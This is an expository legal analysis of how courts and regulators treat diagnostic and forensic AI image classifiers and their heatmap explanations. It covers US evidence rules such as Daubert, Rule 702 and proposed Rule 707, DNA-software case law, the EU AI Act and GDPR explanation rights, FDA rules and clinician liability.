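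For a classifier that reads scans, someone has to decide which field's acceptance counts, since radiologists may accept a product that machine-learning researchers distrust. The wide use of Grad-CAM doesn't show that researchers accept its attribution maps as proof of what a classifier relied on, and several of the studies described earlier are evidence against such acceptance.

The Supreme Court replaced *Frye* in federal courts with *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a morning-sickness drug caused birth defects. *Daubert* lists factors that a judge can weigh flexibly:

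- whether anyone can test the method, and has tested it
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards control how people use it
- whether the field generally accepts it

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now contains the governing test. Under the version in force since December 2023, the side that calls a qualified expert must show that each of these is more likely than not:

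- (a) the expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact
- (b) the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data
- (c) it is the product of reliable principles and methods
- (d) the opinion reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the facts of the case

Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the reason for the amendment. Many courts had treated these requirements as matters for the jury to weigh, when the judge should have decided them first. (Judge Jesse Furman chairs the committee, which drafts changes to the federal evidence rules.)

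Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702(c), a judge could admit a method that nobody understands if its error rate were low enough. An explanation matters most under 702(d), because a good average doesn't show that the method worked on a particular scan. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court held that a judge need not admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's word. An expert who says "the classifier found a nodule, and the classifier is usually right" comes close to offering such an opinion.

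In federal civil cases, disclosure rules also require a hired expert to provide a written report with every opinion, the basis and reasons for it, and the data considered. Lawyers now argue about how far this requirement covers an expert's use of AI. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, in which a federal magistrate judge ordered one side to produce its expert's AI prompts and queries as part of the expert's methodology. The order is on hold while a district judge reviews it.

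Cross-examination depends on what the other side has received. In a Texas case about a factory explosion, an engineer hired by 3M produced about 350 pages of ChatGPT history during his deposition, including a request to show that 3M was "0% at fault". The opposing lawyers questioned him about it at trial, and the jury assigned 3M 30% of the blame. They could question him about his instructions to ChatGPT because anyone can read them, but they could not have done the same with a list of a classifier's activations.

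### A missed nodule under Rule 702

Suppose a radiologist reads a woman's chest X-ray as normal, and 18 months later another doctor finds cancer in her right lung. She lives in a different state from the radiologist, so she can sue in federal court. Her expert, also a radiologist, runs the old film through a commercial classifier. It gives "nodule" a probability of 0.91, and a Grad-CAM map highlights the upper right lung. Her lawyer offers the probability and the map as evidence that the defendant missed a nodule.

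**Helping the jury (a).** The jury has to decide whether the nodule was on the film and whether a reasonably careful radiologist would have reported it. The classifier's score is relevant only to the first question. The map adds a location, which the jury can compare with the site of the later cancer. But it could also make the nodule look more obvious than it was, because the defendant saw the film without a red patch on it.

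Only a test of radiologists can show what a careful radiologist would have seen. The expert could mix the film with a hundred others and give them to 20 radiologists who don't know the outcome. If 18 report the nodule, the patient has a strong case. If 4 do, the classifier may detect what careful doctors can't, and the defendant wasn't negligent for failing to match it.

**Sufficient facts or data (b).** The judge needs to know whether the expert used the original film or a compressed copy, and whether the classifier's developers trained and tested it on patients like this one. A map can reveal that the expert used the wrong file if it highlights an arrow that the second doctor drew on the copy. But a map that highlights the lung doesn't show that the data were sufficient. To decide that, the judge needs a description of the validation films and their number.

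**Reliable principles and methods (c).** Here the error rates do nearly all the work. Say the classifier flags 90% of films with a nodule and 10% of films without one. Those figures sound good, but they assume that the expert ran one classifier once. If she tried five and reported the one that found something, the chance that at least one would flag a clean film is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

provided that the classifiers make their mistakes independently. The defence can't discover this from the map, so it has to ask for a record of every run.

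The map doesn't support the classifier's reliability under (c), and its own reliability needs support. If the expert testifies that the map shows why the classifier answered "nodule", she is relying on a second method. Grad-CAM does well on some of the *Daubert* factors, since researchers can test it and have published a great deal about it. It does badly on the others, since no one has established how often it points to the wrong region for this classifier, and there is no common standard for where to cut off the colours.

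An explanation is most useful at step (d), reliable application. If the map highlights a metal tag, the defence has a good reason to argue that the method failed on this film. If it highlights the lung, the expert can test the map by covering the highlighted spot and running the classifier again. If the probability falls from 0.91 to 0.15, but never drops below 0.85 when she covers patches of the same size elsewhere, that is fairly good evidence that the spot mattered. A lawyer can cross-examine the expert on how she chose the patches.

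The test still can't show that the spot was a nodule. It could be a blood vessel that the classifier often mistakes for one. To assess that possibility, the judge needs error rates on similar films, which may be much worse than the overall rates. If the classifier flags 60% of films with small nodules near the collarbone and 30% of similar films without them, a flag favours a nodule by only 2 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 overall.

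The expert may also be able to see the nodule herself now that she knows where to look. She could then point it out without mentioning the classifier, and mentioning it would mainly make her testimony seem more objective. Under Rule 403, a judge can exclude evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its probative value, and the defence would surely ask the judge to exclude the classifier's output on that ground.

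The case would be different if the hospital's own classifier had flagged the film on the day. The patient could then offer the flag as evidence that the radiologist had a warning and ignored it, whether or not the classifier was right. The classifier's false alarm rate would still matter, because ignoring the warning would be more reasonable if false alarms were common.

### What courts have done with opaque software

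No reported decision appears to have applied these tests to a medical image classifier or to an attribution map offered to explain one. The closest ruling on images may be *State v. Puloka* (2024), decided under *Frye* by a trial court in Washington State. The defence in this murder case offered a phone video that an expert had sharpened with AI software. The judge excluded it because forensic video analysts did not generally accept the method, and criticised the software's opaque method for determining what the picture should show.

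DNA software has a longer record. When several people have touched an object, their DNA mixes, and programs such as STRmix and TrueAllele calculate how strongly the mixture supports the claim that a suspect contributed to it. In *United States v. Gissantaner*, the mixture came from a gun. STRmix attributed about 7% of the DNA to the defendant and gave a likelihood ratio of 49 million. A district judge excluded the result as unreliable, and in 2021 the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals reversed her decision.

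The appeals court applied the *Daubert* factors and did not require a step-by-step explanation of how STRmix reached its figure of 49 million. Scientists could test the software and had, more than 50 peer-reviewed articles discussed it, and many forensic laboratories used it. For the error rate, the court cited a study that compared mixtures with the DNA of 300,000 people known not to have contributed. STRmix correctly excluded them 99.1% of the time, and most of its mistakes came with low likelihood ratios.

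*Gissantaner* is the best precedent for a developer who wants a court to accept validation in place of explanation, but it supports neural networks less than it appears to. People wrote and published STRmix's model of how DNA mixes, so an expert can at least defend its assumptions, whereas no one has written down the criteria a scan-reading classifier uses. The court also had extensive testing of STRmix by many groups, and few medical classifiers have been tested as extensively.

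*State v. Pickett*, also from 2021, concerned what the defence may examine before the judge rules. Prosecutors in New Jersey wanted to use TrueAllele in a murder case. Its maker offered to let the defence inspect the source code under strict conditions, including a million-dollar penalty for a leak. The maker estimated that reading the program's roughly 170,000 lines would take eight and a half years. An appeals court ordered access to the code, along with test records, bug reports and change logs, under a protective order. The court noted that code reviews had found errors in other DNA programs.

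Other courts have been less willing to give the defence access to source code. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court upheld a conviction that relied on TrueAllele, even though the defence never received the code. The reasoning in *Pickett* is stronger, because validation by the maker and its customers can miss a bug that affects only unusual samples.

An order like the one in *Pickett* would have to cover different material for a classifier. The source code of a neural network mostly describes the training procedure and how the layers are arranged, and a reviewer could read all of it without learning that the network relies on a hospital tag. The defence would need the trained weights, the training and validation images (or a good description of them), and permission to run the classifier on films of its choice. With the weights, its expert could compute attribution maps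 instead of relying on those the other side picked.

### Who is the witness?

The Sixth Amendment gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. This right would apply if prosecutors used a classifier's output for a post-mortem CT scan to argue that a victim drowned, but it doesn't apply in a malpractice suit.

In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an expert's testimony violated the defendant's right to confrontation because the expert told the jury what an absent laboratory analyst had written about a drug test. Lower courts disagree about whether an expert may rely on such a report without revealing it. According to Furman, most seem to think an expert may not.

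A classifier's score is harder to fit into this scheme. American courts have mostly held that output a machine produces automatically isn't a statement by a person, so there is no witness to confront. In *Wakefield*, the court rejected the defence's argument that the source code itself was a witness, noting that the program's creator had testified.

For a drowning classifier, the defence would therefore have a strong case for questioning the technician who chose the scans and reported on their quality, but a weak case for questioning anyone about the score. An explanation could change this if an analyst writes under a heatmap that the classifier relied on fluid in the airways. That caption is a human statement, and the analyst should have to defend it in person. A heatmap printed automatically, without a caption, would probably count as machine output like the score.

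### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to an expert who relies on AI, but it does not clearly apply when there is no expert. Suppose the patient in the malpractice case calls a clerk who uploaded the film and printed the result. The clerk offers no opinion, so the patient's lawyer may only have to show that the printout is genuine, which is a much lower standard than reliability.

In May 2025, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8 to 1, with the Justice Department opposed, to publish a new Rule 707 that would close this gap. Under the text reproduced in the committee's hearing papers (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026), machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to satisfy Rule 702(a)–(d) if Rule 702 would apply to the same evidence from a witness. The rule would exempt the output of "simple scientific instruments."

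The public could comment from August 2025 to 16 February 2026. The committee received 59 written comments by the deadline. Only 3 supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. (The minutes don't classify the other two.)

Many critics thought that "machine-generated" covered far too much. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) pointed out that the term would literally include any computer printout. The American Association for Justice also called the rule too broad, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Others objected to borrowing Rule 702 at all. Testimony to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) quoted a request for a "custom-made" rule with separate standards for machines. Furman's committee worried that a custom rule would subject the same classifier to one standard with an expert and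 another without one.

Some commenters feared that proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would encourage lawyers to offer AI results without an expert, the practice it was meant to control, by giving them a recognised way to do so. Supporters thought the rule would stop parties from using AI to bypass the safeguards for human experts, and ACTL's *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows, Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* reports that the American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed it for that reason.

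The Justice Department told the committee in May 2026 that it preferred no rule, because the problem of AI evidence offered without an expert was still hypothetical and judges could already require experts. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, replied that her colleagues were seeing such evidence now.

Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested a narrower distinction, using the example of Cellebrite, a tool police use on seized phones. Its output needs little scrutiny when it only copies the data, but it is doing an expert's work when it analyses the data and names someone as a key contact. Roth warned that a judge today could let an ordinary witness report such a conclusion without any check under Rule 702. Her distinction suits medical images well, since the rule would cover a classifier that labels a scan "nodule" but not software that only stores or displays the scan.

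### The redraft and its treatment of unexplained systems

The committee's new draft replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" and writes out the four Rule 702 requirements. The side offering the evidence would have to give notice before trial. It would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result, but in exceptional circumstances the judge could accept other proof. Members preferred this to two stricter versions. One would have required an expert in every case to establish reliability, and the other would also have required an expert at the trial itself.

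The draft's accompanying note comes closer to requiring explainability than any existing test. Under the note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that its reliability has not been established. An expert can still establish reliability without that explanation by describing how developers trained the system and showing, for example through validation studies, that it has a low error rate.

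This exception could become the normal route for neural networks. It puts the committee closer to Morrison and colleagues, who favour validation, than to those who want courts to insist on interpretable models. Under the note, judges would also consider whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether the system was validated under similar conditions, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing side can access it. These questions are worth asking about the missed nodule, and judges could not answer any of them from a heatmap.

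However, the presumption against unexplained systems may lead a company to offer a heatmap as the missing explanation. A judge who accepts an unfaithful heatmap would admit the result for a bad reason and might examine the validation less closely. The committee could reduce this risk by stating in the note that an explanation needs evidence of its own reliability.

The note acknowledges that an opponent will find AI output harder to attack than a human expert, because nobody can cross-examine it. It suggests bringing in contrary data, showing that the system has been inconsistent, and having the judge warn jurors that machines make mistakes. An opponent with access to the classifier could show inconsistency by shifting the film a few pixels or changing the contrast slightly and recording how much the score changes.

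### From the May decision to the Boston panels

On 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to advance the rule. The changes were large enough to require another round of public comment, and members wanted to hear from technical experts and trial lawyers first. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Before the panels met, Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that represents corporate defendants, again raised the question of whether the rule was necessary in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*.

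The panels took place in Boston on 15 October 2026. Panellists struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). The redraft hadn't solved this problem, because its definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives, which arguably includes a heart monitor that sounds an alarm.

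The committee also discussed a draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes, which could apply to a disputed scan. At present, an image can usually go before the jury if a witness recognises it. Under the draft, if the other side presented enough evidence that generative AI had fabricated the image, the judge could admit it only after finding it more likely than not authentic. CT-GAN fooled radiologists, which shows why recognition is weak evidence. Still, Furman told the meeting that courts had seen few such cases (discussed in N+'s *OpenAI y Meta Advierten al Poder Judicial de EUA*), and only 15 of 931 judges in a survey had encountered a deepfake challenge.

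Neither draft has become a rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. For now, a lawyer who objects to the clerk's printout has to persuade the judge either to apply Rule 702 by analogy or to exclude the printout under a general rule such as 403.

### Treating the classifier's output as hearsay

Another way to fill the gap is to extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, as Vanderbilt law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces his summary. The hearsay rule generally bars witnesses from proving something by repeating what another person told them, but no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. Bellin's change would exclude such statements unless an exception applied.

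The committee had reached the opposite view, that hearsay law probably didn't fit, because the remedy for hearsay is to bring in the speaker for cross-examination, and an AI system can't take the stand. Bellin's proposal relies instead on hearsay law's default of exclusion and on its exceptions, which courts have used for decades to decide which absent speakers to trust.

His approach would work well for the clerk and the printout, but might work less well for a hospital's routine use of a classifier. One exception covers records that an organisation keeps in the ordinary course of its work, and a classifier's reading in a patient's file could qualify unless the opponent showed that it was untrustworthy. The opponent would then have to raise the question of error rates, whereas under Rule 707 the side offering the reading would have to produce them.

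### England and Wales, and Germany

English courts also care more about reliability than about explainability. In criminal cases, expert evidence needs a sufficiently reliable scientific basis. The practice directions for judges list relevant factors, including the quality of the data, the margin of uncertainty, and whether the expert properly explains how safe an inference is. The last factor requires an explanation of how far the court can trust the result, which an error rate would provide better than a heatmap.

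English criminal courts have also long presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. This presumption helped prosecutors convict sub-postmasters using faulty accounts from the Post Office's Horizon system, and in 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change it. The presumption suits classifiers poorly, because a network that relies on a hospital tag is still working as its developers built it.

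In England, a judge would hear the malpractice case without a jury, so arguments about the classifier would mostly affect how much weight the judge gives its output, not whether it is admitted. The patient would have to show that no responsible body of radiologists would have read the film as the defendant did, and a classifier does not belong to any such body.

In Germany, the court normally appoints the expert itself. If the patient had commissioned a classifier's reading, it would count as part of her own argument, and the court's radiologist would comment on it. Both sides could then question the radiologist at a hearing. Germany has no equivalent of the *Daubert* stage. Judges evaluate the evidence freely but must give written reasons for their conclusions, including for any reliance on the classifier.

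Access has also been an issue in Germany, where the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2020 in favour of a driver who wanted to see speed camera data missing from his case file. Courts accept such standardised measurements without examining each one anew, so the driver needed the data to find a specific fault. The reasoning resembles that of *Pickett*. Ontario may go further for civil cases. Its proposed rules would make a party disclose the AI system, how its developers trained it and any prompts, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026).

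## Legal duties to explain diagnostic AI to clinicians and patients

Regulators impose duties when a company sells a classifier and a hospital starts using it, while courts usually examine the classifier later, after something has gone wrong. European law contains three duties to explain AI, although people often speak of them as one.

| Duty | Main rules | Who owes it | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
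| Document the system | AI Act, Articles 11 and 12 | The manufacturer | Regulators and certifiers |
| Let the user interpret the output | AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | The manufacturer | The "deployer", such as a hospital or police laboratory |
| Give reasons for a decision | AI Act, Article 86, and data-protection law | Whoever made the decision | The person affected |

Fulfilling one of these duties doesn't fulfil the others. A manufacturer could give regulators thousands of pages of documentation and still leave a radiologist unable to tell what a score of 0.91 means.

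### Which systems the AI Act covers, and when

Most of these duties apply only to systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. Under the Act's test, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a medical device is high-risk if it falls under a product law listed in Annex I and needs an outside assessment before sale. Diagnostic scan classifiers normally qualify, because EU device law requires an independent certifier, called a notified body, to assess most diagnostic software.

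A forensic system is usually high-risk only if its use appears in Annex III. One entry covers AI that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence. According to the European Commission's *Law Enforcement* page, this includes software that checks whether someone has altered an image, but not software that enhances images, reconstructs crime scenes or matches the marks on a bullet to a database.

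By that reasoning, a police classifier that detects drowning in post-mortem CT scans would probably fall outside this entry, because it produces evidence and doesn't evaluate the reliability of other evidence. It may not be a medical device either, since its purpose is not to diagnose or treat a patient. Annex III could cover an age classifier when immigration authorities use it, because it has a separate entry for examining asylum applications.

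A classifier used in a murder investigation could therefore carry fewer duties than one that looks for lung nodules. That fits badly with the Act's preamble, quoted in Timelex's *Understanding the impact of the AI act for Law Enforcement*, which warns that poorly explained and documented police systems could hamper the right to a fair trial. The Commission's guidelines on classification were still a draft in July 2026, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, so the classification boundary may change.

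A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (CMS, law firm). The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review). Papers written before then give the old dates of August 2026 and August 2027.

These duties may be reduced before they take effect in hospitals. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different part of Annex I of the AI Act. Devices would then formally remain under the Act but be exempt from its high-risk requirements, unless the Commission later reinstated some of them (Petrie-Flom Center, 2026). The Omnibus did not make this change, which disappointed the industry body MedTech Europe (*AI Act deal lands*, 2026). The proposal was still pending when legislators agreed on the Omnibus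 in May, and the law firm Taylor Wessing expects it to be the main means of settling how the AI Act and the medical device rules fit together.

The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states that the Commission should also be able to limit individual AI Act requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection. EU device law applies today and has its own rules on technical documentation, clinical evidence and instructions for use.

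### Documentation and logs

The European Commission's *Article 11* text requires manufacturers to write the technical documentation before they sell the system and to keep it up to date. Device makers combine this documentation with the file that device law requires. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists what the technical documentation must contain. The documentation must state where the training data came from and how the manufacturer selected them, describe the validation procedures, and include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. It must also give the system's accuracy for the groups of people on whom it will be used and describe foreseeable unintended outcomes.

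A careful reviewer of this file might notice that most of the pneumonia films came from one hospital and suspect that the classifier relies on a hospital tag. But the accuracy figures are for groups of people, so a manufacturer could report them by age and sex without reporting them by hospital or scanner. The section on unintended outcomes is more likely to reveal the problem, since researchers have documented this kind of shortcut so often that a maker of chest X-ray software can hardly call it unforeseeable.

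Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the Act sets minimum contents for these logs only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Their logs must include the time of each use and the input that produced a match. A diagnostic classifier's log must support monitoring and help identify risks, but the article doesn't expressly require it to keep the image, the score or the heatmap.

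Deployers must keep the logs for at least six months. In the malpractice example, another doctor found the woman's cancer 18 months after the disputed X-ray, so a hospital that kept logs only for the minimum period would have deleted them by then. Hospitals must usually keep medical records much longer, which is a good reason to store the classifier's output in the patient's file.

### What the user must be able to interpret

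Article 13 requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Under the European Commission's *Article 13* text, the instructions must state the accuracy the manufacturer measured and users can expect, along with circumstances that could affect it. They must include information that helps explain an output only "where applicable". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72*, this transparency is meant to help deployers understand the system and meet their own obligations.

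A manufacturer therefore doesn't have to supply a heatmap. appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* lists explanation techniques among the engineering practices that can help with several parts of Article 13, but a simple table might help a radiologist more. For example, it could show how many patients with scores between 0.9 and 1, at hospitals with similar patients, turned out to have a nodule. The radiologist could then interpret a score of 0.91 without knowing how the network calculated it. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* also interprets current transparency rules as not requiring any specific explanation method.

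Article 14, on human oversight, is harder to satisfy. The European Commission's *Article 14* text requires the people who oversee a system to be able to notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly and override it, and to remain aware of automation bias. It mentions interpretation tools as one thing to take into account, so manufacturers may assume that adding a heatmap is enough to comply.

The trial by Jabbour and colleagues shows why that would be a mistake, because clinicians followed biased models even when the heatmaps highlighted the wrong part of the body. A manufacturer would have better evidence of effective oversight if it gave typical users some wrong advice and counted how often they rejected it. The Act doesn't specify such a test, but a notified body could reasonably ask for one.

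For a forensic system, the police or the laboratory receives the information required by Articles 13 and 14. Neither article requires anyone to give it to the defence. The Act's rule that two people must separately verify a result covers only remote biometric identification, so under the Act one analyst can report that a scan has been altered without a second analyst checking.

### Whether patients can demand reasons

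Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 86* text limits the right to uses listed in Annex III, other than critical infrastructure. The right therefore does not cover a scan-reading classifier that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

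Annex III does contain a few health uses, including deciding who is eligible for public services such as healthcare and deciding how urgently emergency patients need care. According to the European Commission, the first covers software that checks women's eligibility while inviting them for mammograms, but software that only identifies people who need preventive care can fall outside it. Article 86 could therefore let a woman ask for an explanation if she was refused a mammogram, but not if a classifier wrongly read her mammogram as normal.

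It is also unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. In the amended text on Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* page, the Omnibus postpones the main sections on high-risk systems, but not the chapter that contains Article 86. The right has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so a hospital could argue that nobody can use the right until December 2027.

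Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide an equivalent right elsewhere. AlgoSoc takes this as a reference to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Under GDPR Article 15(1)(h), a person subject to automated decision-making can obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". This right depends mainly on Article 22, which covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects.

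A diagnosis that a radiologist makes with a classifier's help is not solely automated, at least formally. But in the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning might apply to a hospital where radiologists approve nearly every classifier result after a glance, though it would be much harder to apply where they read each film first.

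In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), the Court explained what "meaningful information" requires. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

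That last suggestion describes a counterfactual explanation. For a credit score, the company might tell her that a slightly higher income would have changed the answer. For a scan, the equivalent is a counterfactual image, which is much harder to make reliably. The word "actually" also matters because a plausible-looking heatmap that doesn't reflect how the classifier used the scan would not describe the procedure applied.

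The Court also ruled that a company can't refuse an explanation just by claiming a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. Defence lawyers in criminal cases may not be able to rely on this rule, because a separate directive governs data that police process for criminal investigations, and its right of access does not mention the logic of automated decisions. The GDPR doesn't cover dead people's data, so it gives a family no right to an explanation of an autopsy classifier's result.

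The GDPR generally entitles patients to a copy of their personal data, whether or not a decision was automated. This right is simpler than a right to an explanation and may be more useful. A class score stored in a patient's file is personal data, so patients may be able to obtain the score and heatmap even when nobody has to explain them.

### The American exemption for software that clinicians can check

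In the United States, some software escapes regulation as a medical device partly because clinicians can review the basis of its advice. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software has to meet four conditions:

- it does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an ECG machine
- it displays, analyses or prints medical information
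- it supports health professionals or gives them recommendations
- it lets them independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software

A classifier that analyses scans fails the first condition, however well it explains its output. A concept bottleneck that displayed every rating would still be analysing an image. Software that took a radiologist's typed findings, such as "8 mm nodule, upper right lung", and recommended a follow-up from a published guideline could qualify. The distinction is sensible because a doctor can look up the guideline but can't work out a class score from the pixels.

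The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on these conditions, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. For the last condition, the agency looks for a plain-language account of the software's logic, data and validation. The statute itself excludes image analysis from the exemption, so the revision, which isn't binding, couldn't exempt diagnostic image classifiers.

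For software that detects and diagnoses suspicious lesions on images, US federal device regulations require labelling that summarises the performance tests, including separate analyses for relevant confounders such as disease stage and imaging equipment. Such analyses could reveal that a classifier works well only on one hospital's scanners. This requirement calls for evidence of shortcuts more directly than the EU's Annex IV does, but it helps only if the manufacturer recognises the confounder.

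The FDA, Health Canada and the British device regulator published guiding principles on transparency in June 2024. Under these principles, manufacturers should communicate a device's logic, but only when it is available. An FDA draft from January 2025 on AI-enabled devices gives more detail on labelling and suggests a model card, a short summary of what a model does and how well it performs. The draft does not bind manufacturers, and it is not the agency's final advice.

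None of these rules gives American patients a right to an explanation. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis, so patients there at least know to ask about it.

### Following or overriding a classifier

A clinician who accepts a classifier's wrong result or overrides a correct one may have to defend that choice in court. In most systems of negligence law, the court asks whether they took the care expected of a reasonably competent colleague. Following the classifier does not fully protect them from liability, nor is overriding it negligent in itself. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* adds that radiologists remain professionally accountable for their judgement, but legal liability may be shared with hospitals and manufacturers, depending on the country and the circumstances.

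A radiologist who follows a classifier's output should be able to show that they examined the film themselves, used the software for its intended purpose and considered the patient's other findings. If they override it, the most useful evidence is a short note written at the time, such as "flagged area is a vessel, unchanged since 2024", along with the earlier scan that supports it.

Error rates can also help a radiologist defend rejecting a flag. The classifier in the malpractice example flags 90% of films with a nodule and 10% of films without one. If 10 of every 1,000 patients have a nodule, it will flag 9 of those 10 and 99 of the other 990. Only 9 of its 108 flags, or 1 in 12, are correct, so rejecting a flag after examining the film carefully is reasonable. The radiologist still has to show that they examined it carefully, since the same figures would otherwise excuse ignoring every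 flag.

Jurors may not consider an AI system's error rate unless they are told about it. In a 2025 experiment published in *NEJM AI*, Bernstein and colleagues gave mock jurors a case in which a radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain. About 73% sided with the patient when an AI system had detected the bleeding, compared with 50% when the system had also missed it. Telling jurors how often the system's positive results were wrong lowered the 73% figure to about 49%. The effect was smaller in a second case, about lung cancer, and reading a short description is very different from sitting through a trial. Still, the result suggests that a radiologist accused of ignoring an AI warning needs access to the system's error rates.

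A stored heatmap can help either side in a lawsuit. If it highlights a metal tag, it helps the case of a radiologist who overrode the classifier and weakens the case of one who followed it. If it highlights the spot where doctors later found a cancer, it will be persuasive evidence against a radiologist who reported the film as normal, but it may mislead the jury, who already know about the cancer.

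Deleting the maps would be a poor response to this risk. A court may hold missing records against the hospital, particularly if the hospital deleted them after a complaint. Recomputing a map for the trial may not reproduce the original, because the manufacturer may have updated the classifier and methods such as LIME can give a different map on each run. The hospital is safest storing the map the radiologist saw, together with the input image, the score and the software version.

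*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* proposes a 13-step method for investigating such cases, which forensic doctors and engineers adapted from European guidelines on medical liability. In its example, a triage system gives low priority to a patient with chest pain, who then has a heart attack. Investigators would check whether the training data included enough patients with unusual symptoms, and determine what the correct priority would have been. They would then check whether staff entered the vital signs correctly, and test whether the system still performs as well as it did during development.

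Step 5 is less convincing. It sorts systems into "explainable" ones and "black boxes", and lets the retrospective part of the investigation begin once investigators have confirmed the error and verified that they can explain it. Taken literally, this would stop the inquiry whenever a system was opaque, which would reward manufacturers for opacity. It could also lead investigators to accept an unfaithful heatmap as an account of how the classifier reached its result. Investigators could check the inputs and retest the system without step 5, since neither requires an explanation.

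European law on defective products offers a way around this obstacle. A directive that member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026 treats software as a product. If a manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the manufacturer can try to prove otherwise. A patient suing over an opaque classifier could benefit from this presumption without knowing what went wrong inside the network.

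### Should missing documentation keep evidence out of court?

In *Governing Algorithmic Evidence*, Afroze similarly proposes that courts presume a forensic AI system's output inadmissible if the system lacks the technical documentation required by Article 11 of the AI Act. Missing logs would count as a break in the chain of custody, the record of who handled a piece of evidence. Afroze recommends that countries adopt these rules and does not claim that the Act already has this effect in any court, including American ones.

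A judge needs validation data and signed test reports to assess a classifier, and at present the defence may have to fight a trade-secret claim to get them. The proposed presumption would help by putting the burden on the side that chose the tool. Afroze raises the problem that the version of a system researchers validated may differ from the version that produced the evidence. The presumption would help with this too, because Annex IV requires the file to identify the version.

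The AI Act is a weak basis for it, however. Afroze expected the high-risk duties to apply from August 2026, but the Omnibus has delayed them to December 2027 for forensic uses. Even then, the Act will not require the file for many forensic tools. A court would have to either admit bullet-matching software without a file or exclude it for lacking a record that the law never required. The logs are also a weak basis. Afroze describes them as identifying the period of operation and the relevant input data, but the Act requires those minimum contents only for remote biometric identification.

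A complete file doesn't show that the classifier is reliable either. The age classifier that relied partly on the look of the general hospital's films could pass the documentation test with signed reports on films from its two training hospitals, but a university's well-validated research tool might fail it because nobody wrote an Annex IV file. If the tool's result supported an innocent defendant, the presumption would keep out evidence that the jury should hear.

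American judges would gain little from the presumption in its current form, because Rule 702 already requires the side that calls an expert to show reliability. A narrower, more useful rule would require the side offering a classifier's result to give its opponent validation reports, in any format, showing how the version it used performed on cases like the one in dispute. If that side could obtain the reports and chose not to, the judge could presume that they were unfavourable. If a manufacturer refused to give them to a defendant, the judge could order it to produce them under a protective order, as the New Jersey court did in *Pickett*.
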